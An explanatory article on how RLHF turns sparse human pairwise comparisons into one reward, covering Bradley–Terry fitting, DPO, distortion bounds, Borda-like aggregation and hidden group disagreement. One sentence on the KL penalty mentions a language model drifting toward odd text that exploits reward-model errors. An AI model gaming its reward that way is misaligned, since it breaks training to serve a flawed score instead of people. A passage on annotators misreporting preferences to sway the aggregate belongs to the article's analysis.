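# How few comparisons per annotator limit the aggregation of human preferences in RLHF

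## How human comparisons are collected and used in RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training language models on people's judgments of their output. Usually, a person reads two responses to the same request and picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these choices, fit a statistical model to them, and then adjust the language model to produce more of what people tend to choose. Because it trains one model on many people's choices, RLHF also aggregates preferences, somewhat as an election does. Unlike voters, who see the whole ballot, each annotator sees only a tiny part of what there is to decide, often one or two pairs of responses. Annotators also disagree, partly because they are careless and partly because they want different things. Statistics and social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective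 decisions, can be used to study what so few comparisons per person reveal about a whole population.

### From one choice to a trained model

The pipeline took its familiar shape in InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow written requests (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The model is long obsolete, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), still presents its sequence of steps as the standard one. Before anyone compared responses, contractors wrote good answers to some of about 13,000 prompts, and the developers trained GPT-3 to imitate answers of this kind. The resulting model then wrote most of the responses that people compared.

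A comparison is one annotator's choice of the better of two responses to the same prompt. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. One response offers comfort through the user's faith, while the other is secular and says that healing takes time. If an annotator prefers the secular response, the comparison records that choice, but not the reason for it or how strongly the annotator felt.

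Annotators can only choose between the two responses they are shown. If both are secular, their choices won't show who would have preferred a religious one, however many annotators there are. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four responses at a time from a language model in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets included one that leaned towards traditional values. The figure rose to 60% when they asked the model to write all four responses together and give them diverse values.

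InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt instead of judging isolated pairs. A ranking of four responses gives six comparisons, and a ranking of nine gives 36. Comparisons from the same ranking depend heavily on each other. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them into the data as separate items, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they processed all the comparisons from a prompt together. They also dropped ties.

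To learn from comparisons, developers need an assumption about how choices come about. The usual one starts from utility, a number for how much a person values a response. Utility carries strength as well as order: a response worth 0.9 to someone beats both a response worth 0.8 and one worth 0.1, but the gap is far larger in one case. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns utilities into probabilities:

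P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(A) − u(B))))

Here u(A) and u(B) are the utilities of the two responses, and β measures how reliably people choose the response with the higher utility. If A's utility is 1 higher than B's, A wins 52% of the time at β = 0.1, 73% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 5. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, apply the formula to individuals, giving each user their own utility function but all users the same β. Heterogeneity means these differences between users' utility functions, as distinct from the random error that β describes.

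Standard training applies the formula to everybody at once. A reward model, usually a language model whose last layer now outputs a single number, gives each response one score s. Training adjusts the scores to minimise, over all comparisons, the average of

−log [ 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(chosen) − s(rejected)))) ]

If the reward model scores the secular response 0.4 above the religious one, it predicts the annotator's choice of the secular response with probability 0.60, and the loss is 0.51. If it had scored the secular response 0.4 below, the probability would be 0.40 and the loss 0.91. Each training step raises the chosen response's score and lowers the rejected one's, by more when the prediction was worse. The formula has no term for who made the choice, so a second annotator who picks the religious response moves the same two scores in the opposite direction. In this sense, the reward model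 acts as a voting rule.

Scores affect the predicted probabilities only through their differences, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. Doubling every utility while halving β also leaves the probabilities unchanged. A quantity is identifiable if data from an unlimited number of people would determine it. Liu and colleagues point out that pairwise choices identify score differences but not absolute scores, so developers have to fix the zero point by convention, however many annotators they recruit.

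A reward model represents each response to a prompt as a vector of D numbers and, in the simplest case, scores the response with a weighted sum of them. D is 4,096 for the language model LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. Fitting the weights is then a logistic regression on the difference between the vectors of the two compared responses, which is why the model can score responses that nobody has compared. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) makes the same linear assumption about each person's utility.

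With the reward model in place, people leave the loop for a while. The language model answers new prompts (31,144 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm does not chase the score alone. It maximises

average score − τ × KL(new model, reference model)

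where the reference model is normally the one that imitated the written answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the reference, and τ sets the price of moving. (Many papers write β for this weight, which has nothing to do with the β of Bradley–Terry.) Without the penalty, the language model could drift towards odd text that exploits errors in the reward model. Developers can then collect fresh comparisons on the improved model's answers and go round again.

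Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. For any given scores, the best language model under the penalised objective above is known in closed form. It gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(s/τ). Solving for s gives τ times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's new probability to its reference probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so this term cancels when one subtracts their scores. The Bradley–Terry loss can therefore be written in terms of the language model's own probabilities and minimised directly. DPO still learns from the same choices and makes the same assumption about how people choose.

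### A few dozen labellers or a large public

In a dataset of comparisons, n people each make k comparisons, for a total of N = nk. If people contribute unequally, k is an average. The number of people who judge the same pair is r. A total of 240,000 comparisons could come from 40 people who make 6,000 each or from 240,000 people who make one each, and the reward model's loss is computed the same way for both.

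InstructGPT relied on a small group of annotators who each made many comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, chose them by a screening test, wrote detailed instructions and answered questions in a shared chat room. If the contractors had divided the 33,207 training prompts evenly, each would have ranked the responses to about 830 prompts, producing at least about 5,000 pairs, counting ties. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the result reflects the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and themselves. According to *Users as Annotators* (2025), major developers employ full-time teams for this work, and the cost limits its scale. The paper proposes collecting comparisons from ordinary users instead and estimating statistically how attentive each user is.

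Chatbot Arena collects comparisons from the public instead. On its free website, a visitor types any prompt and receives answers from two anonymous models. The visitor votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad", and only then learns the models' names. Because the site is meant to rank models, it fits one Bradley–Terry score per model rather than one per response. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, count 243,329 conversations with votes from 90,051 users up to 21 January 2024, or 2.7 per user on average. Later papers round these figures to 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. Since 2.7 is an average, most users could have voted only once while a few voted dozens of times. By April 2025 the total had passed three million votes, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025).

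The French government runs a similar arena, partly to supply training data in French. *compar:IA* (2026) reports that the arena had gathered 250,000 votes by 7 February 2026. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of the data released in July 2026, counts roughly 208,000 human reactions in a file with one row per conversation turn.

Some research datasets fall in between. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) had 1,500 participants born in 75 countries. Zhang and colleagues built Community Alignment with paid annotators in five countries. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset on how AI agents should handle personal information, collected fewer answers from each person, limiting each of its 599 annotators to one batch of six items.

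| Dataset | People (n) | Comparisons (N) | Per person (k) | Link between answers and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | about 40 | 33,207 rankings, each worth 6 to 36 pairs | about 830 rankings | kept internally |
| Anthropic HH (2022) | 115 or 143 | 169,352 | about 1,200 to 1,500 | absent from the release |
| Chatbot Arena (January 2024) | 90,051 | 243,329 | 2.7 | platform has IP addresses |
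| PRISM (2024) | 1,500 | 27,172 | 19 (median) | released under pseudonymous IDs |
| Community Alignment (2025) | 3,603 | 233,319 | 67 (median) | released |
| PrivacyAlign (2026) | 599 | up to 3,594 | 6 | used to cap submissions |

The rows count slightly different things. PRISM's participants rated each response on a slider, recorded as a score from 1 to 100, and one "comparison" is a message with all its rated responses. In Community Alignment, people picked the best of four responses, which shows that one beat the other three but not how those three rank. For HH, Anthropic's set of comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness, Zhang and colleagues count 169,352 comparisons and 115 annotators, while Chiang and colleagues list 338,704 conversations and 143 users. The number of conversations is exactly double the number of comparisons, presumably because every comparison contains two conversations,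 but the difference between 115 annotators and 143 users remains unexplained.

Annotators judge the same prompts less often than the totals suggest. Arena's visitors write their own prompts, so normally only one person judges each prompt (r = 1). Zhang and colleagues also report one annotator per prompt for HH and PRISM, whereas at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts in Community Alignment.

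Whether comparisons can be linked to the annotator who made them, shown in the last column of the table, can matter as much as k. HH's annotators made more than a thousand comparisons each on average, but the public file doesn't show which comparisons came from the same person. According to Ge and colleagues, collectors typically discard annotator identifiers, which may leave only a single bit of information per person. OpenAI evidently kept the link for InstructGPT, since Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups and tested reward models on the group left out of training. Arena's operators used IP addresses to look for abnormal voters. Averaging can also remove individual annotators' judgments from a dataset. HelpSteer2, another open preference dataset, first appeared with only the mean score of five annotators. A later update added the individual annotations, as *From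 Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes with approval.

### What the aggregate might aim for

Pooling comparisons into one score does not settle what the score should achieve for the people who made them. Suppose 100 people have the following utilities for three possible responses to the user who has suffered a loss.

| | Secular | Balanced | Faith-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 people | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
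| 40 people | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Average | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.64 |

Average utility, which economists also call social welfare, favours the faith-based response. A majority vote favours the secular response, which 60 people prefer to either alternative. Aiyer and Shao adopt average utility as the target for ranking models.

Someone who dislikes inequality would choose differently again. Ge and colleagues define a risk-adjusted welfare as the average utility minus α times the standard deviation of utility across people. With α = 1, the balanced response scores 0.51 and the faith-based one 0.35. They also consider Nash welfare, the average of the logarithm of utility, which gives heavy weight to very low utilities but in this example still ranks the faith-based response narrowly first. Protecting a minority is a separate aim, and one way to do it is to choose the response that gives its worst-served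 group the highest utility. Here that is the balanced response, which everyone values at 0.5 or more.

A developer might also offer several responses and let people take the one they like. Ge and colleagues measure such a set by its top-choice welfare, which is the population average of the utility each person gets from their favourite response in the set. In this example, the best pair is the secular and the faith-based response, with a top-choice welfare of 0.82. This pair leaves out the balanced response, which is the safest single choice.

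These targets require different facts about the population. Finding the majority's choice requires only knowing how many people prefer each response to each of the others. Average utility also depends on how strong those preferences are. If the 60 valued the faith-based response at 0 instead of 0.4, everyone would rank the three responses as before, but the balanced one would have the highest average. Reducing inequality requires knowing the spread of utilities across people as well as their mean, and protecting a minority requires knowing which answers come from its members. To choose a good pair of responses, a developer has to know whether the people who dislike the secular response are the same people who like the faith-based one, which in general requires linking each person's answers about different pairs.

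## What one comparison per person cannot reveal

Suppose a developer fixes a set of responses to one prompt and asks each annotator to compare one randomly chosen pair, without recording who gave which answer. For every pair, the developer learns the win rate, which is the share of comparisons that one response wins against the other. The win rates for all pairs form the win-rate matrix, which holds three separate numbers for three responses and 45 for ten.

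Recruiting more people only makes these win-rate estimates more precise. If 100 people judge a pair, the standard error of its win rate is at most 5 percentage points, and with 10,000 people it is at most 0.5 points. Each answer is a yes or no from a new person, and the chance of a yes is the win rate. Two populations with the same win-rate matrix are therefore equally likely to produce any given dataset, and no statistical method can tell them apart. Much the same is true when people answer many questions but the dataset doesn't show which answers came from the same person, as in the public file of Anthropic's HH.

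Most training methods would not use more information if they had it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field, and most of the methods it covers take only the population's win rates as input.

People can rank three responses in six ways, so it takes five numbers to describe how a population divides among the rankings (the sixth share follows from the others). The win-rate matrix supplies only three. With four responses there are 24 rankings, so the description takes 23 numbers, and the matrix supplies six. Even a full description of the rankings would leave out how strongly people prefer one response to another.

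### Strength of preference

Consider two responses, A and B, and people who choose according to the Bradley–Terry model with β = 5. Utilities lie between 0 and 1. These three populations are very different, but A wins about 55% of comparisons in each:

| Population | A's win rate | Average utility of A minus that of B |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers A by 0.04 | 55% | +0.04 |
| 75% prefer A by 0.2, 25% prefer B by 1.0 | 55% | −0.10 |
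| 55% prefer A by 1.0, 45% prefer B by 1.0 | 55% | +0.10 |

In the 75/25 population, someone who prefers A by 0.2 picks it with probability 0.731, so the majority contributes 0.75 × 0.731 = 0.548 to A's win rate. Those who prefer B by 1.0 pick A less than 1% of the time and add only 0.002, for a total of 0.550. In average utility, the majority contributes 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15 in A's favor, and the minority contributes 0.25 × 1.0 = 0.25 in B's favor. B's average utility is therefore 0.10 higher, although it loses 55% of comparisons. Aiyer and Shao explain that single answers from many people show whether the average probability of choosing A is above one half, whereas a ranking by average utility depends on the average gap in utility, which can favor the other option.

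At β = 5, a 55% win rate for A is compatible with any difference in average utility from 0.13 in favour of B to 0.29 in favour of A, a wider range than the table shows. A is certain to have the higher average only if it wins more than about 63% of comparisons. This threshold rises as people choose more reliably, from 50.5% at β = 1 to 74% at β = 10.

All of this assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is right and that the developer knows β. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) drop both assumptions in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* and ask what the answers to a single pair reveal about the disagreement behind them. In their model, each person has a stable tendency between −1 (always B) and +1 (always A). The win rate determines the average tendency, which is 0.10 when the win rate is 55%. Persistent disagreement is the variance of this tendency across people, which is 0, 0.39 and 0.96 in the three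 populations above.

People may also have no preference to report, because they see a tie, find the responses impossible to compare or want to reject both, and a form with two buttons can't record this. Saravanan and colleagues prove exactly which combinations of persistent disagreement and hidden non-answers fit a given win rate. At 55%, the persistent disagreement and the share of non-answers can take any values that add up to at most 0.99, so long as the non-answers do not exceed 0.90. A win rate of 50% could come from people who all answer at random, from a population where half always choose A and half always choose B, or from people who all think the responses equally good.

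The proof assumes that people without a preference choose by a fair coin flip, which favors the developer. If they tended to click the response on the left, for example, the win rate would no longer measure even the average tendency.

These explanations call for different actions. If people answer at random, the developer should average their answers. If they disagree persistently, it may be better to give them different responses. If they see a tie, the developer might ask a better question. Saravanan and colleagues simulated pairs of all three kinds with matching win rates and gave a decision rule 512 anonymous answers per pair. The rule picked the right action about as often as chance. The researchers generated the data from the constructions in their own proofs, so the simulation illustrates the theorem but doesn't show how often real annotators fall into each group.

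### How much average utility can be lost

A developer who cannot recover average utility might still come close. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how far short a method can fall by its distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that, for some population, people get half the average utility they could have had.

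The proof builds a population in which a minority values one response, A, at 1 and every other response at 0. The majority values A at 0 and every other response at some small number ε. Gölz and colleagues choose the size of the minority so that A wins exactly half of its comparisons. The other responses also beat one another half the time, because each person values them equally, so every entry in the win-rate matrix is 50%.

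At β = 5 and ε = 0.1, the minority has to make up 19.9% of the population. Its members choose A 99.3% of the time and the majority chooses A 37.8% of the time, so A is chosen half the time overall (0.199 × 0.993 + 0.801 × 0.378 = 0.50). Nothing in the data distinguishes A from the other options, even though its average utility is 0.199, about two and a half times the average of 0.1 × 0.801 = 0.080 for each of the others.

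The answers would look the same whichever response was the special one. Given such answers, any method must choose at least one of the m responses with probability at most 1/m, and that response could be the special one. In this example, a method can limit the ratio to 1.43 with two responses by tossing a coin. The best it can guarantee is 2.16 with ten responses and 2.45 with 100.

Letting ε shrink and the number of responses grow leads to the general result. If each person provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

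(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

The bound is about 1.08 at β = 1, 2.53 at β = 5 and 5.0 at β = 10. It holds with unlimited annotators.

The loss occurs because the Bradley–Terry curve flattens as the gap in utility grows. At β = 5, a gap of 0.1 raises the favourite's chance of winning by 12 points, from 50% to 62%, while a gap of 1.0 raises it by 49 points. A gap ten times as large has only four times the effect, because a person who already chooses A almost every time cannot choose it much more often. The minority's strong preference therefore counts for far less, relative to its size, than the majority's faint one. The bound is β/4, the slope of the curve where the utilities are nearly equal, divided by 1/(1 + e^(−β)) − 1/2, the average slope between a gap of 0 and a gap of 1.

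If the function were a straight line, the loss would vanish, because A's win rate minus one half would be proportional to the difference in average utility. One answer per person would then be enough. Gölz and colleagues cite a simpler model, studied by Caragiannis and Procaccia in 2011, in which each person votes for a response with probability equal to its utility. The vote count is then an unbiased estimate of total utility. At β = 1, the Bradley–Terry curve is close to straight over the relevant range, so the bound is close to 1.

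Random errors help by giving some information about how strong a preference is, because people make more of them when they value two responses almost equally. Without errors, a choice shows only which response the person prefers. Gölz and colleagues note that in that older, error-free setting, the unavoidable distortion grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of responses, even for methods that choose partly at random and even after rescaling everyone's utilities to make them comparable. With Bradley–Terry errors, the bound no longer grows with the number of responses, but it does grow with β, so more careful annotators can make this problem worse.

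To choose a realistic β, Gölz and colleagues suppose that a person would pick the worst possible response over the best possible one 1% of the time. This gives β = 4.6 and a bound of 2.34, which they consider quite reasonable for a worst case. They also show that the bound is tight, since one training method, Nash learning from human feedback, never does worse.

One might suspect that the ratio exaggerates the harm. It comes closest to the bound when ε is tiny, and then every response is nearly worthless on average. Other populations of the same form, again with β = 5, show what happens as ε grows:

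| Majority's utility for the ordinary responses (ε) | Size of the minority | Average utility of A | Average utility of the others | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.5% | 0.025 | 0.010 | 2.53 | 0.015 |
| 0.10 | 19.9% | 0.199 | 0.080 | 2.48 | 0.119 |
| 0.35 | 41.6% | 0.416 | 0.204 | 2.04 | 0.212 |

At ε = 0.01, choosing the wrong response loses only 0.015 in utility on a scale from 0 to 1. At ε = 0.35 the ratio is smaller, but the loss is 0.21, about the largest difference possible at this β when win rates are 50%. The population is also plausible, since two fifths of people strongly want one thing and the rest mildly prefer anything else. The bound still describes a worst case. It shows that win rates alone could not rule out that real reward models lose half of the available utility, but it doesn't show that they do.

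The result also treats each response separately and allows people to have any combination of utilities. Assumptions that relate the responses to each other can change the conclusion. For example, Ge and colleagues find that one comparison per person is enough to choose the response that is best on average if everyone's utility is a weighted sum of the same known features.

### If each person compares several pairs

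When k is 2 or more, the argument about identical data no longer holds, because a person's answers can be correlated. In the population with ε = 0.1, suppose that each person compares A with two other responses and makes independent errors. Members of the minority nearly always choose A both times. Across the population, A wins both comparisons 31% of the time, compared with 25% for an ordinary response that one person compares with A and one other response. With enough people, a method that uses each person's pair of answers could identify A, even though every win rate is 50%.

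Gölz and colleagues therefore cannot prove their bound for every method when k is 2 or more. They prove it for methods that give a Condorcet loser, a response that loses the head-to-head comparison with every other response, a probability of at most 1/m. Standard rules such as the Borda count meet this condition. The proof needs only a slight change to the population. If the majority values the ordinary responses at 0.101 instead of 0.100, A's win rate against each of them falls to 49.9%. A is now a Condorcet loser, so these methods must nearly always choose another response, even though A's average utility is still about two and a half times that of any alternative.

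For k = 1 the bound comes from a lack of information, but for larger k it applies only to methods that meet the condition, so a developer could avoid it by dropping the condition. The resulting method would sometimes choose a response that loses to every alternative, and Gölz and colleagues call such a rule "arguably unnatural". Someone who cares only about average utility might argue that A is the best response for this population and that a criterion should not forbid it. But choosing A would be hard to defend if training is seen as a kind of election, because a majority prefers each alternative to A.

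### Which preferences go together

Correlations between a person's answers matter for more than average utility. Consider two electorates, each split evenly between two rankings, where ABC means that someone prefers A to B and B to C:

| | Electorate 1 | Electorate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the people | ABC | BAC |
| The other half | CBA | CAB |
| A's win rate against B | 50% | 50% |
| A's win rate against C | 50% | 50% |
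| B's win rate against C | 50% | 50% |
| First choices | A and C | B and C |
| Pair that gives everyone a favourite | A and C | B and C |

In each electorate, half the people rank the options in the reverse order of the other half, so the vote between any two options is tied. Random errors don't change this. If a person's first choice is worth 1, the second 0.5 and the third 0, the errors of the two halves cancel and every win rate stays at 50%.

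With the same utilities, every response averages 0.5 in both electorates, so a developer could not tell them apart even by learning all the averages, which take strength of preference into account. But the right decision differs. If the developer can offer two responses and let people choose, offering A and C gives everyone in Electorate 1 a utility of 1. In Electorate 2, the same pair leaves half of the people with their second choice, for an average of 0.75. If the developer must offer one response and wants to leave no one badly off, B is the safe choice in Electorate 1, where it is everyone's second choice. In Electorate 2, half of the people like B least, and A is the compromise.

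Win rates therefore don't show whether the people who dislike one response are the people who like another, and asking a million more people one question each would not help. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (2026) also points out that, in general, neither first-choice data nor pairwise comparison data determines the other.

Some familiar voting rules cannot be computed from one comparison per person. Plurality, the rule in most ordinary elections, selects the response with the most first choices. Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz (2024), in *Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes*, prove that nobody can find the plurality winner among m responses by asking about smaller sets. In their model, a developer may choose any t of the responses and learn exactly how the whole population ranks them. One comparison each from unlimited people corresponds to t = 2.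 The result holds for every t below m, so even if each person ranked all but one of the responses, with different people leaving out different responses, the plurality winner could remain unknown.

The two electorates above are the smallest case of their construction. With four responses it works as follows:

- A quarter of the people rank A first and B second, followed by C and D in random order.
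- A quarter have the ranking CBAD.
- A quarter have the ranking DBAC.
- The last quarter put C and D on top in random order, then A, then B.

A is the first choice of 25% of the people, and B is the first choice of nobody. Swapping A and B in every ranking reverses this. But if the developer asks only about A, B and C, people divide equally among the rankings ABC, CBA, BAC and CAB both before and after the swap. The swap also leaves the distribution of rankings unchanged for any other three of the four options. Asking each person about only three options therefore cannot reveal whether A or B is the first choice of 25%, whichever option is left out.

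Halpern and colleagues mix populations of this kind to obtain m populations that each have a different plurality winner but give identical answers to every question about fewer than m responses. A procedure limited to such questions therefore cannot guarantee finding the winner with probability above 1/m, the same as a random guess. They prove the same for the single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the response with the fewest first choices and transfers its supporters' votes to their next choices.

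Other rules can still be computed from one comparison per person. The Borda count gives a response one point for every response that a person ranks below it, so with four responses the points are 3, 2, 1 and 0. Each point corresponds to a comparison that the response would win, so adding up its win rates gives its Borda score. Among rules that award points by rank, only those with evenly spaced points can be computed from pairs. Besides Borda, these include Borda in reverse and the useless rule that gives every response the same score. Having each person rank more responses at a time allows a few more rules. If people rank three of the four responses, for example, the developer can compute a rule that awards 3 points for first place and 1 for second, because a person's first choice comes top in all three sets that contain it and their second choice comes top in one.

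Several rules outside this family also need only the win-rate matrix. Copeland's rule counts how many head-to-head contests each response wins. The minimax rule selects the response whose worst defeat is narrowest, and Kemeny's rule selects the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise judgments. The matrix also shows whether there is a Condorcet winner, a response that beats every other response head-to-head.

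Even for these rules, the number of pairs compared can matter. Halpern and colleagues show that a procedure that always finds the Borda winner without relying on chance may have to ask about every pair, which means 45 pairs for ten responses. Finding a Condorcet winner, or establishing that there isn't one, takes at most 15. A knockout tournament leaves one candidate after nine comparisons, and at most six more are needed to compare it with the responses it has not yet been paired with.

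These are worst-case results about populations that may hold any mixture of rankings, so a developer who knows that people's preferences follow a simpler pattern may be able to do better. But the results explain why it is hard to speak of people's favourite response at all. Community Alignment's annotators gave first choices, but only among four responses. A language model can write any number of others, and the annotators' choices don't show how people would divide over a larger set.

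### Groups in pooled data

Many developers care less about individual rankings than about whether a model serves particular groups. Suppose that A wins 70% of comparisons. Half of the population might choose A 90% of the time while the other half has no preference. Or three quarters might choose A 90% of the time while the other quarter chooses it only 10% of the time, in which case always giving A would fail a quarter of the population. Both cases produce the same win rate, so the win rate does not determine the groups' sizes or preferences. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* also concludes that binary comparisons do not identify users' hidden preferences, even with infinitely many users.

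The main criticism of RLHF in *Position: Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), is that when groups hold conflicting preferences, pooled comparisons cannot reveal both the composition of the groups and what each group wants, regardless of sample size. Training can still appear to succeed because the usual loss measures only how well the reward model predicts pooled answers.

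The paper supports the argument with two synthetic demonstrations. It simulates two groups with opposing preferences over five attributes of a response and fits one Bradley–Terry model to everyone's comparisons. The opposing preferences cancel, and the fitted weights shrink almost to zero, so the model predicts a probability close to 50% for every pair. These predictions match the pooled answers fairly well, with a mean squared error of 0.008, but the error within each group is between 0.06 and 0.07, about eight times as large. If these are errors in predicted probabilities, the model is typically off by about 9 percentage points for the population and about 25 for a group.

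The other demonstration varies how much the groups' preferences differ. When the groups are nearly alike, the error within groups is 1.08 times the pooled error, and at the largest separation it is 4.32 times the pooled error. Pooling therefore does little harm when people mostly agree, but when they disagree, a low pooled error can hide a much larger error within groups.

The simulations measure how poorly a single reward performs when it is fitted to everybody, but they do not by themselves prove the claim about identifiability. A single set of weights cannot represent two opposing groups, so the model would have failed in the same way if every comparison had carried a group label and the training had ignored it. The identifiability claim is stronger and rests on arithmetic like that in the 70% example. It holds as long as nothing else is known about the groups or about how preferences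 on one pair relate to preferences on another.

Testing a model only on the whole population has the same weakness. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which two groups of equal size disagree about whether a city should expand its car-free streets. One group is 80% in favour and the other is 80% against. A model that swaps the two groups' opinions predicts the overall 50-50 split perfectly, but it is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group.

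*Position* proposes that papers claiming to serve diverse users should disclose which groups their annotators belong to, how well the model predicts each group's preferences, how much the data leave undetermined, and how far the results depend on the assumed mixture of groups. Developers could adopt most of this without changing how they train, but they cannot report how well a model predicts each group if they have only anonymous comparisons.

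## How pooled training turns comparisons into one collective ranking

Win rates leave much about a population's preferences undetermined, but a reward model still has to give every response a single score. When annotators disagree, the training loss determines whose preferences count for more. The Bradley–Terry loss suits noisy comparisons that all reflect one shared ranking. When developers apply it to people who want different things, it acts as a voting rule, even though nobody chose it for that purpose.

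### The Borda count inside the loss

Suppose that a prompt has a fixed set of responses, that annotators compare every pair equally often, and that the number of answers is unlimited. Suppose too that the reward model can give each response any score, whatever it gives the others. Let p(x, y) be the share of comparisons that x wins against y, and let σ(t) stand for 1 / (1 + exp(−t)), so that the model predicts a win rate of σ(s(x) − s(y)). Each pair then adds this amount to the loss:

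−p(x, y) log σ(s(x) − s(y)) − p(y, x) log σ(s(y) − s(x))

If s(x) rises slightly, this amount changes at the rate σ(s(x) − s(y)) − p(x, y), which is the predicted win rate minus the real one. At the best fit, no small change to s(x) can lower the loss, so these differences must cancel out across all of x's rivals:

sum over y of σ(s(x) − s(y)) = sum over y of p(x, y)

The right-hand side divided by the number of rivals is x's Borda score, the share of its comparisons that it wins. The fitted model therefore matches each response's average win rate, even though it can be wrong about every pair. Adding ½ to the left-hand side, for an imaginary comparison of x with itself, makes the sum run over the same list of scores for every response, so it depends only on s(x) and increases with it. A response with a higher Borda score therefore always gets a higher fitted score.

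According to the 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues, the equation goes back to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results, though the early proofs assumed that the Bradley–Terry model was true. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, brought the result to RLHF and showed that it holds under hidden context, their term for anything that affects the answers but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity. In Anthropic's HH dataset, some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, so the instruction they followed becomes hidden context when the two sets are pooled.

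Three responses with the following win rates show what the rule does.

| | Real win rate | Win rate predicted by the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 45% |
| A against C | 55% | 70% |
| B against C | 90% | 75% |

The Borda scores are 0.575 for A, 0.65 for B and 0.275 for C. With C's score fixed at 0, the fitted scores are 0.86 for A and 1.08 for B. The reward model therefore ranks B first, although A beats both B and C in direct comparisons. It also predicts that B would beat A, but B loses that comparison 60 to 40. More data would not help, since these are the scores for an unlimited number of answers.

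If people answer without error, these win rates could come from a population in which 50% have the ranking ABC, 35% BCA, 10% CAB and 5% BAC. More people rank A first than B (50% against 40%), but more also rank A last (35% against 10%). The Borda count favours broadly acceptable options, so B's win over C outweighs its loss to A. Halpern and colleagues mention the classic complaint that such a rule favours bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

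Whether B is the wrong choice depends on what the developer wants. Suppose everyone values their first choice at 1 and their last at 0. If the second choice is worth 0.5, B has the higher average utility, 0.65 against 0.575. If the second choice is worth less than about 0.29, A has the higher average, even though the win rates are the same.

The next stage of training can turn a small gap in scores into a large gap in behaviour when τ, the weight on the penalty for moving away from the reference model, is small. If the reference model wrote A, B and C equally often, then at τ = 1 the trained model would write B 47% of the time and A 38%. At τ = 0.1 it would write B 90% of the time and A 10%. DPO has the same solution in this idealised setting.

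Annotators who understand the rule can also exploit it by misreporting their preferences. If a third of the people with the ranking ABC claimed to prefer C to B, B's Borda score would fall to 0.567 and their favourite, A, would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive, drawing on known results about voting. An annotator would need to know roughly how everyone else votes. That seems unlikely for a paid contractor, but less so for an organised group on a public website.

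As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues fit a distribution of possible scores to each response instead of a single number. On the HH dataset, this identified cases in which helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. But their definition of hidden context includes both random error and real disagreement, which are impossible to tell apart using anonymous comparisons. A wide distribution therefore indicates that the reward model lacks some relevant information, but not what that information is.

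### When mixed preferences still fit

If the win rates fit the form the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the fitted model would reproduce all of them, and B could not overtake A. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give the exact condition. Each response x must have a positive number h(x) such that the odds of x beating y equal h(x)/h(y). The odds of A beating C must then equal the odds of A beating B multiplied by the odds of B beating C. In the example, these are 1.5 to 1 and 9 to 1, so the odds of A beating C would have to be 13.5 to 1, a win rate of 93% rather than the actual 55%.

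Pukdee and colleagues also describe the condition in terms of how the data arise. Win rates have Bradley–Terry form if, for each prompt, the winning response is drawn from a distribution of winners and the losing response is drawn independently from a distribution of losers. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability among winners to its probability among losers. Conversely, any Bradley–Terry win rates could have come from such a process. If developers produce the winner by editing the loser, the two responses are not independent, and the Bradley–Terry model may fit badly.

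The Bradley–Terry model can fit a population's pooled comparisons perfectly even when people disagree. If half the population ranks three options ABC and the other half ranks them CBA, the model fits perfectly by giving all three equal scores, although nobody considers them equally good.

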